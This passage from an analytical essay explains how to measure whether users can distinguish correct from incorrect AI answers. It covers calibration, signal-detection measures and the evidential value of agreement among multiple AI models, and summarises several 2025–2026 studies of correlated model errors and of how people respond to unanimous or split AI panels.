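People who write about AI often say that users need "calibrated" trust, meaning roughly that they should trust a system as much as it deserves. In statistics, calibration has a narrower meaning. A person is well calibrated if, of the answers she calls 70% likely to be correct, 70% are correct. Distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones is a different skill.

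The Brier score, a common way to grade probability judgements, separates the two. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, so lower scores are better. If one groups the judgements by stated probability, the score breaks down as follows:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + π(1 − π)

Reliability is the average squared gap between the probability stated for a group of answers and the share of them that are correct. Despite its name, it measures error, so 0 is perfect. Resolution is the average squared gap between the share correct in each group and the share correct overall (the base rate). It measures discrimination, and higher is better. The last term depends only on the base rate.

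Suppose that half the answers a traveller sees are correct and she says "50%" to every one. Her reliability is a perfect 0 because she is right half the time, as she predicts, but her resolution is also 0 because she can't tell which answers are correct. Suppose another traveller says "70%" to every correct answer and "60%" to every incorrect one. Her resolution is 0.25, the highest possible at this base rate, but her reliability is a poor 0.225. If she accepts only answers she rates above 65%, her Δ is 1. If she accepts anything above 50%, as she might if she believed her own numbers, she accepts everything and her Δ is 0. Calibration can therefore matter for Δ, because people need to know how to act on their own sense of an answer.

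*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports a training experiment that clearly improved calibration, with little evidence that it improved discrimination. Three hundred novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They first practised with feedback, then saw predictions from an AI classifier that was right about 94% of the time, and finally judged new images without the AI. One group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. Another saw probabilities that matched its accuracy, and a third saw only its classifications.

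Only the group that saw the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated, with its reliability error falling from 0.063 to 0.041. Its resolution also rose by 0.010, but this was not credibly more than in the other groups. All three groups became slightly more accurate at classifying the cells, by 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points, with no evidence of a difference between them. The people who saw overcautious probabilities started giving fewer extreme answers, so they seem to have learned mostly to be less sure of everything.

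The participants were judging cells rather than deciding whether to accept an AI's answers, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about panels. But a panel could easily have the same effect. Users who see AI systems disagree often enough may lower their confidence in every answer to a more realistic level without getting better at picking out the wrong ones, and a researcher who measured only calibration would count that as a success.

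### Studies that measure discrimination directly

Other researchers have used different names for the components of Δ. Campagner and colleagues list a 2022 definition by Brachman and co-workers, under which H is "appropriate reliance" and F is "inappropriate reliance". Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, report Δ itself as "action discrimination".

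Their 210 participants read recorded conversations in which a person told an AI model, GPT-4.1, which puzzle piece to place. The model picked the right piece only about 36% of the time. Participants chose whether to accept the move, undo it, ask the AI to explain or verify it, or give a clearer instruction. Some saw only the model's original reply, which was often vague. Others also read a precise description of the chosen piece, or saw the AI's board. Two more groups read the description and, on some moves, a statement that the AI was unsure. One of these groups saw the statement only on moves the researchers knew were wrong, while the other saw it wherever the model's uncertainty was high.

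The table gives the average acceptance rates that Poelitz and colleagues report. The values of d′ and c are calculated here from those averages and are approximate.

| What participants saw | H | F | Δ | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reply | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.007 | 0.02 | −0.79 |
| Description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 0.215 | 0.61 | −0.49 |
| Description, doubts on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 0.373 | 0.98 | −0.14 |
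| Original reply and the AI's board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 0.348 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Description, doubts from the AI's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 0.100 | 0.25 | −0.13 |

Here Δ and d′ rank the displays in the same order, so caution alone doesn't explain the improvements. The description alone cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and barely changed acceptance of right ones. The two groups that read expressions of doubt were about equally cautious, with c near −0.13 in both, but d′ was almost four times as high when the doubts appeared only on wrong moves. The model's own uncertainty predicted its mistakes poorly. When it led to a doubt on a correct move, participants accepted the move 49% of the time, compared with 87% for the same moves with the description alone.

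AI systems sometimes disagree about correct answers, so a disagreement flag on a real panel would resemble the poorly aimed doubts in at least one respect. The more often this happens, the closer the resemblance would be. The experiment also recorded what people said they would do about conversations that had already taken place, and rejecting a good move had no consequences for them.

Participants also rated from 0 to 100 how likely each move was to be right. Poelitz and colleagues used these ratings to calculate each participant's AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the participant rated a randomly chosen correct move higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUC averaged 0.50, no better than guessing, for people who saw only the original reply. AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, so someone who becomes more doubtful and takes 20 points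 off every rating keeps the same AUC.

That makes AUC useful alongside Δ, and unlike d′ it does not assume bell curves, but it does need ratings. Calculated from accept-or-reject decisions alone, AUC equals (1 + Δ) ÷ 2, which is 0.575 for the single-answer group in the battery experiment and 0.65 for the panel group. It is then just as sensitive to caution as Δ. A high AUC also does not guarantee good decisions, since a traveller may rate the wrong answer lower and still pack the battery.

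Direct measurements like these are still unusual. Of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues list in their review, only one uses signal-detection sensitivity and response bias as outcomes. That study was a quiz with a chatbot that sometimes made up answers.

### Choosing a measure

Every measure below except the agreement and switch fractions requires the experimenter to know which answers are correct.

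| Measure | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions and the AI's answers | Whether the AI was right, and whether the user already agreed |
| Switch fraction | A first answer and a final one | Whether switching helped |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | A first answer and a final one | Whether the user judged the advice or just followed an AI that is usually right |
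| RAIR and RSR | A first answer and a final one, with enough disagreements of both kinds | Cases of initial agreement, and cases in which the user and the AI are both wrong |
| Δ, with H and F | Accept-or-reject decisions on correct and incorrect answers | Whether a change came from caution or better judgement, and how much the user already knew |
| d′ and c | The same decisions, two bell curves of equal width, and a correction for rates of 0 or 1 | The number and cost of wrong decisions |
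| AUC for each participant | Ratings of correct and incorrect answers | Whether people act on their ratings |
| Brier reliability | Stated probabilities | Whether the user can tell correct answers from incorrect ones |
| Brier resolution | Stated probabilities | Whether the probabilities are realistic, and whether people act on them |

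## How much agreement among AI systems reveals about correctness

How much the traveller can learn about A's answer from the votes of systems B and C depends on how accurate the systems are and whether they tend to make the same mistakes. These two factors limit Δ for anyone who decides from the votes alone, even if they use the votes perfectly.

### Three independent systems

Suppose that AI systems A, B and C each answer 80% of yes-or-no battery questions correctly and err independently, so B is no more likely to be wrong when A is wrong. A proposes an answer. If it is correct, B and C both agree with it when both are correct, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If it is incorrect, they both agree with it when both are wrong, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The probabilities that only one or neither agrees can be calculated in the same way.

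| Who agrees with A | Probability if A is correct | Probability if A is incorrect | Share of all questions | Chance that A is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both B and C | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.985 |
| Only one of them | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Neither | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, which also takes into account that A is right 80% of the time to begin with. For a unanimous panel:

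P(correct | both agree) = (0.8 × 0.64) ÷ (0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.04) = 0.512 ÷ 0.520 ≈ 0.985

If B agrees with A and C does not, the traveller should be exactly as confident as if she had seen only A's answer, because B's agreement multiplies the odds that A is right by four and C's disagreement divides them by four. If she ends up more doubtful than she would be with A's answer alone, she is giving C's answer more weight than B's.

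This cancellation is exact only if all the questions are equally hard. Suppose each system is right 95% of the time on half the questions and 65% of the time on the other half, which still averages 80%. A dissent is then also a sign that the question is hard. The chance that A is correct falls to 70% with one dissenter, and is 96% with a unanimous panel. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the traveller could reasonably lose a little confidence after seeing a single dissenter.

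### The largest possible Δ

Return to equally hard questions, and let a₂, a₁ and a₀ be the probabilities that a user accepts A's answer when two, one or none of the other systems agree with it. If she decides from the votes alone, then:

H = 0.64a₂ + 0.32a₁ + 0.04a₀

F = 0.04a₂ + 0.32a₁ + 0.64a₀

Δ = H − F = 0.60a₂ − 0.60a₀

She gets the highest Δ, 0.60, by always accepting A's answer when both other systems agree with it and always rejecting it when neither does. Her response to a single dissenter doesn't affect Δ, but it changes H and F. Accepting answers with one dissenter gives an H of 0.96 and an F of 0.36, while rejecting them gives an H of 0.64 and an F of 0.04.

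The same reasoning works for any display. The best rule is to accept after every pattern of votes that is more common with correct answers, and reject after every pattern that is more common with incorrect ones. This gives:

Largest Δ = ½ × the sum, over all patterns of votes, of |P(pattern | correct) − P(pattern | incorrect)|

This quantity is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which here is ½ × (0.60 + 0 + 0.60) = 0.60. A user who knows something about batteries, or who also reads the systems' reasoning, can do better.

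A flag that shows only whether the panel is split also limits Δ to 0.60, but the user can reach that limit only by rejecting every flagged answer. She would then reject 36% of A's correct answers, and 60% of the flagged answers are correct. With a vote count, she can reach the same Δ while rejecting only 4% of the correct answers.

Removing system C doesn't lower the limit on Δ either. B alone agrees with 80% of A's correct answers and 20% of its incorrect ones, a difference of 0.60. On this simple account, the third model in Perplexity's Model Council doesn't raise the best possible Δ above that of Microsoft's two-model Council, but it does help users make more correct decisions. With two systems, a user relying on the votes can be right at most 80% of the time, which she could also achieve by accepting every answer. With three, she can be right 89.6% of the time by rejecting A's answer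 only when both B and C disagree with it. A panel of five would raise the limit on Δ to 0.79.

More answer options can also raise the limit. Suppose each question has four options, and a system that errs is equally likely to pick any of the three wrong ones. When A is wrong, B agrees with it only by making the same mistake, which has a probability of 0.2 ÷ 3, or about 0.067. Both other systems disagree with A 87% of the time when it is wrong and 4% of the time when it is right, so the limit is about 0.83. If only one of them disagrees, A's answer is more likely to be correct than if the user had seen it alone (91% compared with 80%), because the system that agrees with A is unlikely to have reached the same wrong answer by chance.

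That gain depends on errors being spread across the options. If every system that errs picks the same tempting wrong option, the question effectively has two options, and the limit returns to 0.60.

### Two ways of using the same votes

Suppose someone in the single-answer condition cannot tell A's correct answers from its incorrect ones and accepts 80% of both. Two other users, Ana and Ben, see the panel on two-option questions. Ana accepts 90% of A's answers when both other systems agree with A, 50% when one does and 20% when neither does. Ben accepts 100%, 80% and 20% in the same three cases. Ana's H, for example, is 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.744.

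| | H | F | Δ | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer, 80% accepted blindly | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0 | 68% |
| Ana | 0.744 | 0.324 | 0.42 | 73% |
| Ben | 0.904 | 0.424 | 0.48 | 84% |

Ana and Ben both tell correct answers from incorrect ones far better than the user who sees one answer. Ben accepts more correct answers and fewer incorrect ones than that user. Ana accepts fewer of both, and she would make more right decisions (80%) if she accepted everything A proposed.

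Her main mistake is how she reacts to answers with a single dissenter. If she kept accepting 80% of those answers and changed nothing else, her H would rise to 0.84 and her F to 0.42, and she too would beat the single-answer user on both counts. Whether a display works may therefore depend heavily on how people react to two-to-one splits, and experiments are needed to measure that.

### Proposing the majority's answer

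An assistant could count the votes for the traveller and propose the majority's answer instead of A's. All three systems are right with probability 0.512 and exactly two are right with probability 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. A user who accepts every majority answer without looking at the votes has a Δ of 0, even though she does as well as someone who uses the vote count in the best possible way.

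Showing her the votes now helps less than before, because choosing the majority's answer has already used some of the information in them. Of the correct majority answers, 57% come from a unanimous panel, compared with 8% of the incorrect ones, so the limit on Δ falls from 0.60 to 0.49. An experimenter who changed the proposed answer and the display together could therefore find a lower Δ among people even though they made better decisions.

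### Condorcet's theorem and visible dissent

The rise from 80% to 89.6% is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. If voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority's accuracy increases with the size of the group and approaches 100%.

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that users also see more disagreement as a panel grows. A panel of K systems, each right with probability p and wrong with probability q, is not unanimous with probability 1 − pᴷ − qᴷ. In the three-system example this is 1 − 0.512 − 0.008 = 0.48, so the traveller would see a split on nearly half her questions even though nothing has gone wrong with the panel.

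Sasahara and his co-authors use a stricter measure, "visible dissent", which requires at least two votes on each side. They chose it because people may react differently to a lone dissenter than to a shared minority view, and because one system's error cannot produce such a split. Three systems can never split this way, but larger panels often do. The figures below assume that each system is right 80% of the time.

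| Number of systems | Majority correct | Any disagreement | At least two votes on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 48% | 0% |
| 5 | 94% | 67% | 26% |
| 9 | 98% | 87% | 56% |

Sasahara and colleagues then compare how quickly visible dissent and a correct majority approach certainty as the number of systems, K, grows. If each system is right with probability p and wrong with probability q, the chance of a unanimous or nearly unanimous vote shrinks roughly as pᴷ, while the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly as (4pq)^(K/2). These rates are equal when p² = 4pq, which gives p = 0.8. Below that accuracy, visible dissent eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority. This first happens at 14 systems if each is right 70% of the time, and at 6 if each is right 60% of the time. At 80% or above it never happens, though dissent still becomes common. With 20 systems that are each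 right 90% of the time, the majority is correct in more than 99.999% of cases, but users see at least two dissenters in about 61%.

The crossing point matters little for today's products, which show two or three systems. Even in large panels, reaching it has no particular effect on users, since a divided panel can still have a correct majority. Sasahara and colleagues offer the crossing point as a guide to which panel sizes researchers should test, and they leave open how people respond to splits.

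Their formula for the meaning of a given vote is more useful. If the winning side leads by d votes, then:

P(majority correct | lead of d) = 1 ÷ (1 + (q/p)ᵈ)

For the traveller's panel, this gives 0.985 for a three-to-nothing vote and 0.80 for two to one, as before. Only the size of the lead matters, so an 8–6 vote is no better evidence than a 2–0 vote. If 14 systems are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right in 93.8% of cases overall, but only 84.5% after an 8–6 vote. People are therefore right to trust the majority less after such a narrow vote.

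### How often real systems disagree

Two independent systems that are each right 80% of the time disagree on 32% of two-option questions. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) found similar rates on harder tests with more options. Pairs of models that scored above 60% gave different answers to 16% to 38% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions across 14 disciplines, and to 17% to 32% of the 448 expert-level science questions in GPQA.

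These rates don't show that real systems err independently. Two wrong systems raise the disagreement rate when they choose different wrong options and lower it when they make the same mistake, and a single percentage doesn't separate the two effects. Yang and Wang also used existing answers collected by the makers of MMLU-Pro and of HELM, Stanford's collection of benchmarks, so the rates describe earlier models.

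More accurate systems can disagree less often. When two systems give different answers to a question with one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong, so two systems that are each right 95% of the time can disagree on no more than 10% of questions. As systems improve, users will see fewer disagreements, and whether they catch the remaining errors will depend on how often the systems give the same wrong answer.

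Consumers who compare chatbots outside benchmarks see plenty of variation. In September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues asked the web versions of ChatGPT and Gemini 117 real shopping questions, three times each (*If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, 2026). For the same question, the websites that the two services showed as sources overlapped by only 5.4% on average, and 76.7% of comparisons had no website in common. Among answers that recommended something, ChatGPT stated a preference in the first person in 79% and Gemini in 7%.

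"Which phone should I buy?" has no single correct answer, so this kind of disagreement is weak evidence of error. Each service also varied between requests, and its three responses differed on whether to label any product the best for 27% to 40% of the questions, depending on the service. A shopper who asks ChatGPT and Gemini once each may therefore see a difference that she would also have seen by asking ChatGPT twice.

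Lenz Research also concludes, in a company study of fact-checking rather than shopping, that the answer a user gets can depend on which model she asks. That would be a good reason to consult several models, but it does not show that their agreement is evidence that an answer is correct.

### Correlated errors

Suppose all three systems learned from the same popular forum post that power banks never need an airline's approval. They would all wrongly say "yes" to the 30,000 mAh battery. The traveller would see a reassuring unanimous vote, even though B and C would in effect be repeating A's mistake.

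In a simple model, B and C both copy A's answer with probability c, whether it is right or wrong, and otherwise answer independently, each with 80% accuracy. On two-option questions, the chance that both agree with A is c + 0.64(1 − c) if A is correct and c + 0.04(1 − c) if A is wrong. The difference, 0.60(1 − c), is the limit on Δ.

If c is one half, the limit falls to 0.30. A unanimous answer is then correct 86% of the time instead of 98.5%, and the panel splits on 24% of questions instead of 48%. When the panel does split, the votes are as informative as before, because a split can occur only when B and C answer independently. The harm comes from unanimous wrong answers, because the traveller sees no disagreement to warn them.

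In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how far real systems are from being independent. Nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. The correlation between two models' records of right and wrong answers averaged 0.39, where 0 would mean no association and 1 would mean that they were wrong on exactly the same items.

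Kohli converted this into a number of effective votes with a formula from survey statistics:

Effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

For k = 9 models, this formula gives about 2.2 votes; for three models, it would give about 1.7. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%. Kohli calculated that independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors more correlated.

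Choosing models from different developers reduced the correlation very little. Pairs from the same developer had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different developers, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different developers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a correlation of 0.59. Microsoft's Council also pairs an OpenAI model with an Anthropic one, though it uses other versions for a different kind of work.

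In the copying model, the correlation between any two systems' errors is exactly c. Setting c to Kohli's average of 0.39 would lower the limit on Δ from 0.60 to 0.37. But correlated errors do not always lower the limit this much. In the earlier example with easy and hard questions, the varying difficulty alone gives the systems' errors a correlation of 0.14, yet the limit is still 0.60. Finding the limit for a real display therefore requires measuring how often each pattern of votes appears with correct and incorrect answers.

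Kohli's correlation measures how often models are wrong on the same items, whether or not they give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong option. Across 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, the rate among 349 models was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

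Such overlap reduces the advantage of having more answer options. In the four-option example, if two wrong systems picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, the limit would fall from 0.83 to roughly 0.73, even if they were still wrong on different questions. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even across different companies and designs. Comparing the most accurate systems may therefore expose a smaller share of their mistakes than comparing weaker ones.

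### When polling fails to raise accuracy

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether polling models makes their answers more truthful. They drew 25 answers per question from each of five openly available models and combined the 125 answers in five ways, including by simple majority and by weighting answers by the models' stated confidence. The questions were yes-or-no or true-or-false and covered facts, common sense, expert knowledge and forecasts of events after the models' training. None of the five methods consistently beat a single answer, and on the forecasts they all did about as well as guessing.

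In another test, the researchers showed models random strings of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance, with correlations of up to 0.35. The strings had no correct answer, so shared knowledge cannot be the only reason models give the same answers.

The most worrying results came from 35 yes-or-no questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult expert test. The five models' average scores ranged from 10% to 28%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. On questions like these, agreement is a sign of error. If three independent systems were each right only 20% of the time, a unanimous answer would be correct just 1.5% of the time. The systems would disagree on 48% of questions, the same rate as three systems that were each right 80% of the time, so users couldn't tell the two groups apart by how often they disagreed.

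These samples are small, with 100 questions in each of the other three sets. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* reports the same conclusion but appears to be a later version of the same work, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

The title *Consensus is Not Verification* is a fair warning, but agreement among AI systems can be evidence of correctness even when polling them doesn't improve accuracy. With two systems, there is no majority to follow, so polling cannot improve on either one. But if they are independent and each is right 80% of the time, an answer they agree on is correct 94% of the time, and when they disagree, each answer has a 50% chance of being correct.

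In Kohli's data too, the majority answer of nine models was barely more accurate than the best single model, but agreement among the models helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The majority answer was correct on 90.9% of the 319 unanimous items and 63.1% of the 681 split ones. If the majority answer is used as the proposed answer, the panel was unanimous for about 40% of the correct proposals and 10% of the incorrect ones. A flag that showed only whether the panel was split could therefore produce a Δ of at most about 0.30.

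Users would have to reject every split answer to reach that figure, including 60% of all correct answers. They would make the right decision 54% of the time, compared with 72% if they accepted everything. A full vote count would probably allow a higher Δ, since the flag is the same for an 8–1 vote as for a 5–4 one. Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which the human annotators disagreed, so the panel may do better on questions with clearer answers.

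The results in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, are more encouraging. When models erred, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so when the majority was wrong, at least one model still gave the correct answer about 90% of the time.

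A disagreement flag would have appeared in all the cases where the majority was wrong and a dissenting model was right. Its value depends on how often it would also have appeared when the majority was right, which could be very often with 15 models. A vote count would not help much in the cases the majority got wrong, because fewer models gave the correct answer. Users would have to read the dissenting model's reasons and recognise that they were better.

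### Where wrong answers scatter

Agreement can be much better evidence of correctness when there are many possible wrong answers. A maths competition problem, for example, may have hundreds of possible answers, and systems that make mistakes at different steps usually get different numbers. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) tested four models from different developers on seven benchmarks. All four gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of the 500 problems in MATH-500 and on none of the 60 problems from AIME, an American maths competition. On MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options, the figure was 14.3%.

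Liu also compared the models' agreement with the usual method of asking one model repeatedly and taking its most common answer. Both methods chose from the same 12 candidate solutions to each problem. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, agreement among different models led to the correct answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for one model's most common answer. On GPQA's science questions, the gap was only 2.6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

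The MATH-500 result and *Consensus is Not Verification* could both be right if shared errors are rare in maths but hard to detect when they occur. In that paper, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues used questions from MATH, the larger set that MATH-500 comes from, and found that when several models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. That figure covers only questions that several models got wrong, whereas Liu's 0.4% is a share of all questions, most of which the models got right. The teams also used different models and different definitions of a shared error.

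Liu's study calls for some caution because it is a preprint by a single author, and because the four models' most common answer was correct on only 46% of the MMLU-Pro questions, although Yang and Wang had found earlier models that scored above 60%. If the scoring sometimes marked correct answers as wrong, some of the apparent shared errors on MMLU-Pro were actually correct answers.

The difference between maths and multiple-choice questions is still what the calculations would predict. Agreement is weaker evidence on the traveller's battery question because it has only two possible answers, so any two systems that get it wrong must give the same answer. The panel's agreement would be better evidence if she asked each system to calculate the battery's watt-hours, because different mistakes would then usually give different numbers.

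## What users do when the systems agree

People follow a unanimous panel of AI systems more often than they follow a single system, whether the panel is right or wrong. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) measured this in *More Isn't Always Better*, using questions with known answers and panels of one, three and five AIs.

### Panels of one, three and five

The researchers recruited 348 adults through Lancers, a Japanese crowdsourcing site, and gave each 50 cases from one of three prediction tasks. In the income task, participants read profiles from 1990s US census data and predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the recidivism task, they predicted whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years. In the dating task, they saw how someone had rated a partner at a speed-dating event and predicted whether that person wanted to meet the partner again.

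Participants first made their own prediction and were right 64% of the time on average. Then they read the AIs' advice and made a final prediction. The AIs were decision trees, simple programs that sort cases by a series of tests, and each was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, turned each tree's main reasons into a short explanation. Participants read the explanations one after another and had to tick the main features behind each AI's prediction.

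In the income task, people who saw three AIs were right 73.7% of the time, and those who saw one were right 70.6% of the time. In the dating task, the medians were 68% with three AIs and 64% with one. Panel size made no statistically significant difference in the recidivism task, and people who saw five AIs were not significantly more accurate than those who saw one in any task.

These gains don't show that people became better at telling good advice from bad. The majority of three AIs can be right more often than any one of them, so people may simply have had better advice to follow. For the income task, one can check this by working out H and F over all the cases. With one AI, which was right 70% of the time, participants' final answers matched its advice 86% of the time and were correct 70.6% of the time:

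0.70H + 0.30F = 0.86

0.70H + 0.30(1 − F) = 0.706

With one AI, the solution is H ≈ 0.90 and F ≈ 0.76, so Δ is about 0.15. With three AIs, final answers matched the majority 89% of the time, and Δ depends on how accurate the majority was. Δ was about 0.19 if the majority was right 70% of the time, about 0.15 if it was right 73% of the time, and 0.09 if it was right 76% of the time. The more the panel improved the advice, the less these results support the idea that it also improved people's judgement of that advice.

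### Following a unanimous panel

People were clearly more likely to switch to the AI's answer when the systems were unanimous. Tsuchiya and Baba measured this with the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements with the AI in which people adopted its answer. For panels, they counted the majority's answer as the AI's answer.

| Advice shown | Income | Recidivism | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
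| One AI | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| Three AIs, unanimous | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Three AIs, two to one | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Five AIs, unanimous | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Five AIs, four to one | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Five AIs, three to two | 30% | 21% | 28% |

Participants switched to the answer of a unanimous panel of three 20 to 30 percentage points more often than to the answer of a single AI. They switched to the answer of a two-to-one majority less often than to that of a single AI. Over all cases, the two effects largely cancelled out. The switch fractions for three AIs were 64%, 40% and 45% in the three tasks, and switch fractions did not differ significantly between panel sizes.

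Users who disagreed with a unanimous panel of three AIs also read three explanations against their view, compared with one for users who disagreed with a single AI. Some of the extra switching may therefore be a response to the number of explanations rather than the number of AIs that disagreed.

Unanimity was common, too. In the income task, users' final answers matched the majority in 97% of unanimous cases, 73% of split cases and 89% of cases overall, which implies that about two-thirds of the cases were unanimous. Three independent AIs that were each right 70% of the time would agree on only 37% of cases. The trees were all trained on the same 500 cases, so unsurprisingly they often made the same mistakes.

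The next table uses RAIR, the rate of switching to correct advice, and RSR, the rate of keeping a correct first answer against wrong advice. Because each question had two options, RAIR + RSR − 1 gives Δ for the cases in which people first disagreed with the advice. Tsuchiya and Baba do not report these Δ values, which are calculated here from the published averages.

| Advice shown | Income | Recidivism | Dating |
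|---|---|---|---|
| One AI | 0.59 + 0.49 − 1 = 0.08 | 0.36 + 0.73 − 1 = 0.09 | 0.42 + 0.56 − 1 = −0.02 |
| Three AIs, all cases | 0.65 + 0.38 − 1 = 0.03 | 0.43 + 0.68 − 1 = 0.11 | 0.48 + 0.58 − 1 = 0.06 |
| Three AIs, unanimous | 0.90 + 0.21 − 1 = 0.11 | 0.54 + 0.42 − 1 = −0.04 | 0.59 + 0.32 − 1 = −0.09 |
| Three AIs, two to one | 0.46 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.06 | 0.31 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.06 | 0.37 + 0.65 − 1 = 0.02 |
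| Five AIs, all cases | 0.69 + 0.51 − 1 = 0.20 | 0.42 + 0.73 − 1 = 0.15 | 0.40 + 0.61 − 1 = 0.01 |
| Five AIs, unanimous | 0.99 + 0.20 − 1 = 0.19 | 0.68 + 0.58 − 1 = 0.26 | 0.63 + 0.44 − 1 = 0.07 |
| Five AIs, four to one | 0.80 + 0.51 − 1 = 0.31 | 0.35 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.15 | 0.43 + 0.62 − 1 = 0.05 |
| Five AIs, three to two | 0.31 + 0.68 − 1 = −0.01 | 0.22 + 0.84 − 1 = 0.06 | 0.24 + 0.67 − 1 = −0.09 |

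In the income task, people who saw one AI kept 49% of their correct answers when it was wrong, while people who saw three kept 21% when all three were wrong. RSR was also much lower with unanimous panels of three than with single AIs in the other two tasks. People also corrected more of their own mistakes with unanimous panels, so RAIR was higher in all three tasks. The two changes roughly offset each other, and Δ within the unanimous cases is close to zero.

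The figures for five AIs look more dramatic, but some come from very few participants. In the dating task, RSR for unanimous panels of five averaged 0.44, with a standard deviation of 0.53. Numbers between 0 and 1 can have that average and spread only if there are nine or fewer of them, so at most nine of the 32 participants ever had a correct first answer and then faced five wrong AIs. The Δ of −0.15 for four-to-one panels in the recidivism task has the same problem, since its RSR comes from at most ten people.

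### Δ within and across patterns of votes

In the recidivism task with three AIs, Δ was −0.04 for unanimous panels, 0.06 for split panels, and 0.11 over all cases. The overall value can exceed the other two because panels are unanimous more often when the advice is correct.

The traveller's panel of three independent systems, each right 80% of the time, makes this easier to see. Both other systems agree with 64% of A's correct answers and only 4% of its incorrect ones. Suppose that she pays attention to nothing except whether the panel is unanimous, and accepts 95% of unanimous answers and 60% of the rest. Among unanimous answers she accepts correct and incorrect ones equally often, so her Δ is 0. Her Δ among split answers is also 0. But over all the answers:

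H = 0.64 × 0.95 + 0.36 × 0.60 ≈ 0.82

F = 0.04 × 0.95 + 0.96 × 0.60 ≈ 0.61

Her Δ is 0.21, and all of it comes from accepting unanimous answers more readily. For someone who reacts only to unanimity, the general formula is:

Δ = (share of correct answers that are unanimous − share of incorrect answers that are unanimous) × (acceptance when unanimous − acceptance when split)

In her case, this is (0.64 − 0.04) × (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.21.

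The recidivism figures fit this pattern. The averages imply that the panel was unanimous in about 52% of the disagreements in which its majority was right and 21% of those in which it was wrong, a difference of 0.31. People switched to unanimous panels 56% of the time and to split ones 28% of the time, a difference of 0.28. The formula multiplies these differences to give about 0.09, which accounts for most of the overall Δ of 0.11. The shares are rough because the published figures average each person's rates and some people had no cases of a given kind.

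In the income task the opposite happened. Δ was 0.11 for unanimous panels and 0.06 for split ones, but only 0.03 overall. By the same rough method, panels were unanimous in 56% of disagreements where the majority was wrong and 43% where it was right. Many cases where the AIs were unanimous and right don't count as disagreements, because participants had already reached the correct answer. When participants did disagree with a unanimous panel, the panel seems to have been right only about half the time, but they switched to its answer 84% of the time.

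This would also explain why their accuracy on unanimous income cases did not improve after they saw the advice. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that their accuracy was already high, and both explanations could be true. When a person disagrees with a unanimous answer, that disagreement is evidence that the answer may be wrong, but these participants mostly abandoned their own answers.

So a low Δ among unanimous answers is not a good reason to hide the panel's agreement from users. It does show the danger of trusting unanimous answers that are wrong. If systems B and C copy A half the time, the panel is unanimous on 52% of A's incorrect answers instead of 4%. The same traveller, behaving as before, would then have an F of 0.78 and a Δ of only 0.11. Her habit of trusting unanimous answers would still help a little overall, but it would make her more likely to accept A's answer in just over half of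 the cases where A is wrong.

### Two AI helpers in a quiz

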